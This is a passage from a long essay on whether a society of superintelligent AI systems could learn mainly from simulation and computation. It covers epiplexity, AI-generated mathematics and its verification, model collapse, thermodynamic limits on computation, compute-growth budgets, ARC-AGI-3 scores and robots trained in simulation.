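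Their remedy is a quantity called epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program P that predicts the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one, P*, that minimises this total:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P*|. The second term, calculated for that program, measures how much of the data still looks random to a learner with that much time.

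For a long series of coin tosses, the best program gives heads and tails equal chances. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero, even though every toss is unpredictable. For a large collection of chess games, a longer program that recognises common tactics is worth its extra length because it predicts the moves much better.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata made of a single row of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

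| Rule | Behaviour | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and easy to predict | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. A society could therefore use a vast amount of computing power to run a virtual world that produces only noise or repetition.

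Predicting data may also take more knowledge than producing them. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from a model. The model learned to infer the missing entries from each sequence, which the generating program never had to do. So one agent's simple behaviour could teach another agent something that neither knew before.

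None of this breaks the data processing inequality, which means that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. AlphaZero only worked out consequences of the rules of chess, and a simulated liver likewise reveals only what follows from its code. Computation helps with the outside world when existing data contain a fact that nobody has extracted, as the observations of Uranus did before Le Verrier used them to locate Neptune. A science may have extracted only a small part of the information in its data.

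Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure but not its usefulness for a particular task. For example, a society could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting any closer to curing a disease.

In *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, Okanohara (2026) approaches the same puzzle through the process of learning instead of its content. He describes training as moving a range of possible models from one distribution to another, and derives the minimum amount of what he calls entropy production needed to do so in a finite time. He stresses that this differs from the heat a computer gives off. His proof assumes simplified training with a constant level of noise, so it does not show how fast a superintelligence could learn.

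### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics is the strongest example of how a society of superintelligences could build its own world, because theorems follow from axioms much as chess positions follow from rules. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced, covering 372 problems or groups of problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that uses more computation.

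A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents working together found it in less than four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. Those agents were a modest version of the society this view describes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $1 in ten years.

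The society would still need to know which of its proofs were right. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had one. That figure may date from the release, since OpenAI promised to add more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covered the first withdrawals. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain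 errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the large share without a Lean version.

Some of the results concern the limits of computation. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. If the proof is correct, it supplies some of the negative results about approximation that theory has lacked, and those limits would apply to a superintelligence too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the day after the release that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Later in October, OpenAI announced a result in the other direction, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed that this hypothesis was true and limited how fast any algorithm could solve a certain kind of problem.

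Understanding has lagged behind checking elsewhere too. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anybody understood it. Nobody had finished verifying it by late November. In the most extreme example, from outside the 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced in November with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs within a day, which is too little time for a person to read its 17 million lines of Lean.

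According to Infobae, mathematicians also told Scientific American that some of the questions behind the 722 manuscripts were so specific that the model might have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did pose some of the questions, it was doing some of what open-ended learning requires.

### Learning from one's own output

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, and a society that learned from its own unverified writing might get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained another on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

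Suppose, for example, that a model estimates the spread of people's heights from 100 measurements and then generates 100 new heights for its successor, which does the same. With a common estimation method, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation. About 37% of it remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. Unusually tall and short people disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them.

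The experiment mostly describes a society that throws away its original data. Even in the 2024 study, keeping a tenth of the human text made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then compared replacing old data with adding to them. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When each generation added its output to everything that came before, the error never exceeded a fixed multiple of its first value:

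1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Experiments with language models showed a similar pattern. Adding data prevents runaway decline but doesn't by itself produce new knowledge.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that selecting generated data with a verifier could prevent model collapse, even if the verifier was imperfect. AlphaZero trains only on its own games and improves because the rules determine the result of each one. Similarly, e15 reports that AI companies value proofs that pass Lean's checks as training data because they are free of the usual errors. Model collapse is therefore a serious danger only where a society discards its records or has no reliable way to tell good output from bad.

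### The missing outside judge

Even in mathematics, a proof checker does not replace all human judgment. It confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but people have to check that those definitions describe the problem they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

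The dispute over another OpenAI result is about what its theorem states, so both sides could accept all of the code and still disagree about what it achieved. In October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, has a consistent foundation. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked the Lean statement against the problem and was satisfied that they matched, although the members did not claim to understand the written proof fully. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem specifically excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties.

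Outsiders may also find results in an AI system's proof that go beyond the problem the system worked on. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays an early December report that researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, examined a published OpenAI proof about computer circuits and noticed that it contained the solution to a harder problem than the one OpenAI's model had worked on.

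A society of superintelligences could use some of its members as judges, and might not need people for this work if those members were much better than human mathematicians. The judges would need to differ from the members whose work they judged, for the same reason that KataGo needed a different kind of opponent. Variety among the judges would not be enough for claims about the physical world. A thousand members could agree that a simulated bridge was safe because they had all used the same wrong figure for the strength of the steel, so someone would have to test the steel itself.

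### Solipsistic superintelligence

The remaining objection concerns people as part of the environment. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi et al., 2026) argues that a system optimised on its own, for a world that stays the same, will do badly among others who adapt to it. Once the system starts to act, the others change their behaviour, and what it learned in training no longer matches its situation. For example, if a navigation app sends every driver down the same street because it predicts light traffic there, the street fills up and the prediction becomes wrong.

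They do not expect larger models to solve the problem, because no amount of past data would let a system predict the new patterns that emerge once everyone has adapted. Even if a system could predict them, they argue, that would not give it the right to control people's lives. They want developers to test AI systems against partners and opponents who respond, and to design institutions that can keep up with the systems they govern.

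This concerns knowledge as well as cooperation. It resembles Reed's use of Hayek, but it does not assume that people's choices are impossible to forecast. Some adaptation is predictable, and an app could allow for the traffic it causes. A society that trained its members on one another would also be less solipsistic than a single system, since each member would have to deal with others who adapt. But the members might only become good at dealing with minds like their own.

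Experiments with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, support both points. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves worked together extremely well but did much worse with people, who did not share the habits the agents had developed. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained agents with a more varied group of artificial partners, which included earlier and less skilled versions. These agents worked considerably better with people, although their training used no human data.

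## The view that energy sets the ceiling

Every game that a society of superintelligences plays against itself uses electricity and gives off heat. Some writers therefore think energy sets the final limit, though the limit they describe is on computation rather than knowledge. They reason that nearly any goal, such as knowledge, beauty or happiness, requires computation, that computation requires free energy, and that even a very advanced society can capture only a limited amount of it.

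### Why erasing a bit costs energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat only if it loses information. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to speculate, in the 1950s, that this minimum applies to every logical operation.

The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be worked out from its output. AND returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so if it returns 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. But two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state, so the difference the bit no longer holds must remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

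Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive the amount from basic thermodynamics. (This is Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, not the Michael Timothy Bennett who wrote about computational dualism.) A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. After erasure, its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this takes heat equal to T times the rise in entropy, and the energy for that heat has to come from work done on the bit:

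W ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvins, about the temperature of a warm room, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In 2012, Antoine Bérut, Eric Lutz and colleagues tested Landauer's principle with a microscopic glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions, representing 0 and 1. They erased the bit by forcing the bead into one position regardless of where it started. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat released came to the predicted minimum, kT ln 2.

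### From erased bits to brains

At room temperature, one joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) applies this limit to the arithmetic that AI chips do. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought assumes ten erasures per operation. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

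If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle estimate mentioned earlier, then one brain-equivalent on 2025 chips needs 100 watts, about five times what a real brain uses, and a one-gigawatt power station can run ten million of them. But in a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough, and some estimates fall well outside that range.

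| Assumed operations a second per brain | Brain-equivalents per gigawatt, chips of 2025 | With chips 200 times better | At Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion | 200 billion | 3,000 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million | 2 billion | 30 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 20 million | 300 billion |

The factor of 200, which Forethought cites, is the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of how far the present kind of silicon chip can still improve. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* includes the energy lost in both the transistors and the wires between them. The table covers only arithmetic. A brain-equivalent would also need software that gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, and nobody has shown how to write it.

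Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains 64 AND gates and more than 50 adders, and most of these erase about one bit each time they operate. Unless engineers redesign the circuit to preserve its intermediate results, the count is closer to 100. Reliability also takes more energy. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), so a bit with a barrier of only kT ln 2 would flip about half the time. A barrier of 40 kT reduces the probability to about 4 in 10¹⁸, but a switch that dissipates this energy each time it operates uses 58 times Landauer's minimum. These two corrections lower the limit to about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which is about 5,000 times the efficiency of 2025 chips.

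A comment on the LessWrong post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* suggests a much lower limit, with room for only a thirtyfold improvement, based on an estimate of a million transistor switches per operation. But the estimate is for a games console, which works with longer numbers than AI chips often do, and the commenter questions whether an operation has to erase a million bits. The estimate is evidence of how much present designs waste, but it is weak evidence of the physical minimum.

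Chips have been approaching the limit for decades. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that rate, chips would perform 200 times as many computations per joule after 12 years and three million times as many after 34, but progress has slowed since about 2000.

### Why heat is a problem before speed or memory

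Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change from one state to another. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer that has turned all its matter into energy. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, using an argument that other physicists criticised.

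Memory has a limit as well. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold no more than 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a litre, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but only a black hole reaches it. Lloyd's computer would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

A society would run out of energy long before it reached these limits. At room temperature, the Sun's entire output could power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, roughly 1/4,000 of the number of operations Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform in that time. Even if that computer never erased anything deliberately, it would have to correct its errors and get rid of the resulting heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion failed. At that error rate, it would still need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's output.

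*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial. Even running at the lower serial limit, a one-kilogram computer that erased one bit per operation at room temperature would use about 9,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Computing without erasing

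Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that loses no information. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and the input can still be recovered from the output because the gate keeps those two bits.

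A reversible program keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until the memory is as it was at the start. It still needs energy to supply the blank memory that receives the answer and to correct errors. Bennett and colleagues point out that it also loses energy to a kind of friction. The loss per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes.

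Suppose a society runs its gates at half speed. Each operation wastes half as much energy, and each gate performs half as many operations a second, so it gives off a quarter of the heat. The same power can then run four times as many gates, which together do twice as much work. This helps if matter is plentiful and the work can be divided up, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last would take twice as long. Errors also accumulate with time, so below a certain speed, correcting them uses more energy than running slower saves.

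Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. Forethought mentions that such computers could exceed its limit but does not estimate by how much. If reversible computers become practical on a large scale, Landauer's limit will no longer cap useful calculation, and hardware, time and errors will matter more.

### What a colder computer gains

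The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvins it is a hundredth of what it is at 300. On Earth, however, a refrigerator has to pump the heat into the warm surroundings. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ to a warm one T₂ takes work of at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1). Erasing a bit at T₁ releases at least kT₁ ln 2 of heat, and adding the work needed to move it brings the total to at least kT₂ ln 2, the same as the minimum for erasing the bit at T₂.

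In deep space, a computer could radiate its heat away without a refrigerator, but a surface at one-tenth the temperature radiates only one ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre. A perfect radiator needs about 2.2 square kilometres to get rid of one gigawatt at 300 kelvins, and about 22,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Wales, at 30 kelvins. The colder computer could perform ten times as many erasures with the same power.

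### Whether to wait for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced civilisations would gather resources and then aestivate (sleep through the warm season) until the universe had cooled, when the same energy would allow more computation. This might explain why astronomers have seen no aliens.

Radiation from the early universe fills space and has a temperature of about 3 kelvins. It cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A joule saved until then could power about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it can today. By this reasoning, the Earth's mass, turned into energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

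The civilisation would have to defend its territory and keep its members from using the saved energy early. It would also do better not to wait for the lowest temperature, because heat radiates away so slowly at that point that it would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic temperature is 10⁻⁸ kelvins, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years.

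Bennett and colleagues reply that the proposal overlooks other places to put the entropy. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature. Suppose there are two tanks, each holding a kilogram of water, one at 350 kelvins and the other at 290. An engine running on the difference could power a bit eraser and put the entropy into the cooler tank until both were at 320 kelvins. This would erase at most about 4 × 10²⁴ bits, whatever the temperature of outer space. The universe is full of such differences, for example between stars and planets, and a civilisation can use them whenever it likes.

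Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had evened out every difference within its reach. With all its matter at one temperature T₁, it could still exploit the gap between that and the background temperature T₀. The most bits it could erase would be:

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T₁/T₀ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₀))

C is the heat capacity of the civilisation's matter. If both temperatures start equal and the civilisation waits until the background is 100 times colder, the part in brackets comes to about 94. If it uses each small temperature difference as soon as it appears, the total is close to zero. It could still avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated containers and storing its entropy there, if it could find matter to build them.

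The rebuttal is convincing, since waiting is an advantage only if all waste must go into the background radiation. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They caution that their model leaves out much of cosmology, so it may not describe the very distant future. Before then, it implies that a society that needs a lot of energy has reason to take control of more matter, but not to stay dormant.

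### What learning itself costs

All these calculations treat a bit as a bit, whether or not it contains anything worth knowing. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, ask what it costs to keep a memory of a changing environment. At each moment, the system's state contains some information about the present signal, I_mem, and some about the next one, I_pred. When the signal changes, the average energy wasted is:

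W = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

with information measured in bits. A weather sensor whose state holds ten bits about today's weather but only four about tomorrow's therefore wastes at least 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Still and colleagues call the useless part nostalgia. They conclude that a device with a memory can approach Landauer's limit only if it predicts as well as possible.

The proof assumes that the system starts in equilibrium, stays in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and settles into each new state in a way that depends only on its current state and the signal. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds the condition that the system's free energy falls as it settles. The most important assumption here is that the system does not influence the signal. The result therefore applies to a weather station but not to a laboratory, where experimenters change something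 to see what happens.

*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (Goldt and Seifert, 2016) shows that when a simple neural network learns to classify examples, the information it gains cannot exceed the total entropy that learning produces. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extends this limit to a network that learns a rule from a teacher and applies it to new cases. The rule has to separate the examples with a single flat boundary, as when someone sorts fruit by whether its scores for colour and softness add up to more than a set number. The proof does not cover modern networks, which have many layers and learn far more complicated rules.

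Even if a similar bound held for AI models, it would hardly matter. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that each store 16 bits of learned information. At kT ln 2 per bit, learning all of it would take 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, less than the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 2025 chips takes about 10¹³ joules, some 20 orders of magnitude more. Nearly all of that energy goes into searching for good weights rather than storing what the search finds.

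Okanohara's theory of training adds a penalty for haste, which he calls the "epistemic speed limit":

Σ ≥ D² / τ

Σ is entropy production in his special sense, τ is the training time, and D measures how far training has to move the distribution of possible models. Halving the training time doubles the minimum entropy production. Besides constant noise, he assumes that training follows a fixed objective downhill. Training achieves the minimum entropy production only if it takes a direct route at a steady pace, which it may not do in practice. He infers that people who claim intelligence could grow instantaneously or arbitrarily fast overlook this unavoidable entropy production, but it isn't heat, so the minimum isn't an energy requirement.

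For practical comparisons, *Bits per Joule* proposes measuring how much structure a system learns per joule, using epiplexity, and how much control over its surroundings it gains per joule. The paper distinguishes the energy a machine draws from the heat that the theorems restrict, because the heat can be much smaller.

### Forethought's budget

Forethought combines the physical limits with an estimate for software to work out how far effective compute could grow from its 2025 level.

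| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 5 to learn as efficiently as a person, and 4 to 10 beyond that |
| Better chips | 6 | Landauer's limit with ten erasures per operation |
| More energy on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and energy capture 3,000-fold |
| More energy from space | 9 | Solar collectors capture the Sun's whole output |

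A software intelligence explosion, which uses no new chips, could draw only on the 12 orders of magnitude from software. Better chips would raise the total to 18, energy on Earth to 23, and the rest of the Sun's output to 32. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would use up 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years. Forethought presents the budget as a rough note, has limited confidence in it, and says progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits.

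The energy figures are fairly plausible. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in 2025, or very roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1 to 3 million gigawatts, about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The whole economy seems less likely to capture 3,000 times as much energy as it does now, because that is about a third of this sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity could not supply that much even if they covered the entire planet. AI chips could still reach 1% if total energy use grew less and they took a larger share of it. The Sun radiates about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a billionfold increase is physically possible with collectors in space, but this doesn't tell us how soon anyone could build them.

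The chip figure is less certain. With ordinary circuits and reliable switches, the calculation above gives just under four orders of magnitude instead of six, while reversible computing could raise it well above six.

The software entry has the weakest support, although it is the largest that doesn't require building anything. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit and the Sun has a known output, but no law of physics fixes how efficient a learning algorithm can be. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain performing 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, because that would make the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is equally useful in both cases, people learn five orders of magnitude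 more efficiently.

With the brain figures used earlier, that gap could be three to seven orders of magnitude. Like Davidson's comparison of training data, this one omits what people inherit from evolution. The remaining four to ten orders of magnitude rest on the judgement that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that their learning materials could be much better, and that evolution works without foresight. These are sensible reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't establish how much. If both ranges are taken at face value, the software entry could be anything from 7 to 17.

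It also concerns training. A method that trained a model with a trillionth of the energy would not necessarily reduce the energy needed to run each copy, so the 12 orders of magnitude cannot be applied to the number of brain-equivalents per gigawatt.

### What more computation would buy

It is unclear how much capability 23 or 32 orders of magnitude would produce. Genewein and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, 23 orders of magnitude yield 23 steps. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. Walsh adds that the answer depends on how intelligence is measured, since exponential growth on one scale is linear on another.

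The best measurements concern text prediction. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of their language models fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in training computation. If that trend continued while computation grew by 12 orders of magnitude, a quarter of the error would remain. The trend cannot continue forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Genewein and colleagues also say that such laws have been reliable only over a limited range. A small fall in the average error can still make a large difference in ability, for example if it lets a model finish a long proof without a mistake.

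Walsh doubts that more computing power would make machines much more intelligent. He says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also points out that if each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. The halving is only an illustration, and he gives no evidence for that rate. The dog example is a good argument against equating speed with intelligence, but a society can also use extra computation to train larger models and search more possibilities. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman by computing more, without any change to its program.

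Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, gives the most pessimistic answer. He considers an ideal learner that searches for a program that explains its data, and shows that each additional bit of complexity doubles the energy the learner needs. He cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Even using all of those operations, a learner with no prior knowledge could not be sure of discovering anything more complex than about 400 bits. By the same calculation, the 20 orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from chips and energy would let the learner find programs only 66 bits (about eight typed characters) longer.

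Özkural himself stresses that learning in stages is a way around this. Finding a theory of 1,000 bits in a single search would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. If the theory can be built up in 25 stages of 40 bits, and the learner can recognise each one when it finds it, about 3 × 10¹³ attempts are enough. Chips from 2025 could make that many attempts with negligible energy if each were short. A proof checker can confirm that a stage is correct in mathematics, but in biology this may take an experiment.

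## Does simulated practice hold up in the real world, and how fast can experiments go?

The views differ mainly on whether skills learned in a virtual world still work outside it, and on how often a theory in biology needs a new experiment to check it. Both are empirical questions, and results from 2025 and 2026 bear on them.

Experiments with robots could settle much of the argument about virtual worlds. If machines that had practised only in simulation handled unfamiliar physical work as well as machines with years of real practice, that would favour the view that a society of superintelligences can build most of the world it learns from. If they succeeded only in proportion to the real experience used to build the simulation, that would favour Kelly and Reed, who think learning proceeds at the pace of the physical world. If the simulation needed only a few real trials to correct it, that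 would support the view that a little observation can teach a lot.

The most useful number for experiments is e, the factor by which better planning reduces the time they take. It had a large effect on the result of the calculation based on Amdahl's law. Kelly would expect e to stay low however clever the planner was, while Yudkowsky would expect it to keep rising as AI systems improved. A society can also run experiments in parallel or shorten each one, to an extent that depends on the field.

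### Learning the rules of a strange game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that measures how much experience a player needs to understand something new. François Chollet, who expects growing intelligence to run into new bottlenecks, designed it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on first sight.

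The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

Here h is the number of moves a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the AI system needed. If the human took 10 moves, a system that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the test comes close to measuring sample efficiency alone.

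When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% on a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes down. The games are the same, so much of the gap between the two scores reflects memory rather than an ability to learn from few examples.

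With the second harness, Astra on its highest setting used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, but once a leading model works out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from a little observation, and it came less than six months after the best models had scored below 1%.

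Astra also used computation in place of experience, which is worthwhile when moves are scarce and electricity is plentiful. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried.

Practice on similar puzzles may have helped, at least with the earlier record. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Reed would expect this pattern. However, the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers.

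None of this measures physical skill. The game pauses while the player thinks, shows everything exactly and responds in the same way every time. A robot carrying a full cup has to deal with a slippery handle and a slightly blurred picture, and it can't undo the mistake if it drops the cup. ARC Prize itself says that its games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Robots that practised in simulation

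Engineers call the step from virtual practice to a physical machine sim-to-real transfer. *MolmoB0T* (2026) challenges the belief, held by most engineers for years, that a robot needs at least some real practice to make this step. Its robot program, MolmoBot, learned to move from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations alone. The simulator randomly varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions so that a real kitchen would look like one more variation on what the program had already seen.

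In 120 real trials of picking things up and putting them down, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a leading robot model whose developers had used more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time. A copy of an older design, π0, trained only on MolmoBot's simulated data, reached 46.5%. It clearly beat the original π0, which had learned from real robots, so the data mattered as well as the design.

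MolmoBot is the strongest recent result for simulated practice, but it mostly concerns objects on tables. When a version for a mobile robot tried to pull open real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. MolmoBot learned its movements in simulation, but it started from a model already trained on a large collection of real-world images and text, which gave it much of its ability to recognise objects such as mugs.

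In one study of a humanoid robot, simulated demonstrations were almost as useful as the same number of real ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, photographed a real room with a smartphone and built a digital copy of it. People then steered a simulated robot through 15 demonstrations of each task, and software varied these to produce thousands more. The real robot later succeeded 43.3% of the time after training on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, 46.7% with 100 real ones, and 66.7% with 800 simulated ones. Simulation did better because it could supply more demonstrations, but producing them was only about 1.8 times as fast as collecting real ones.

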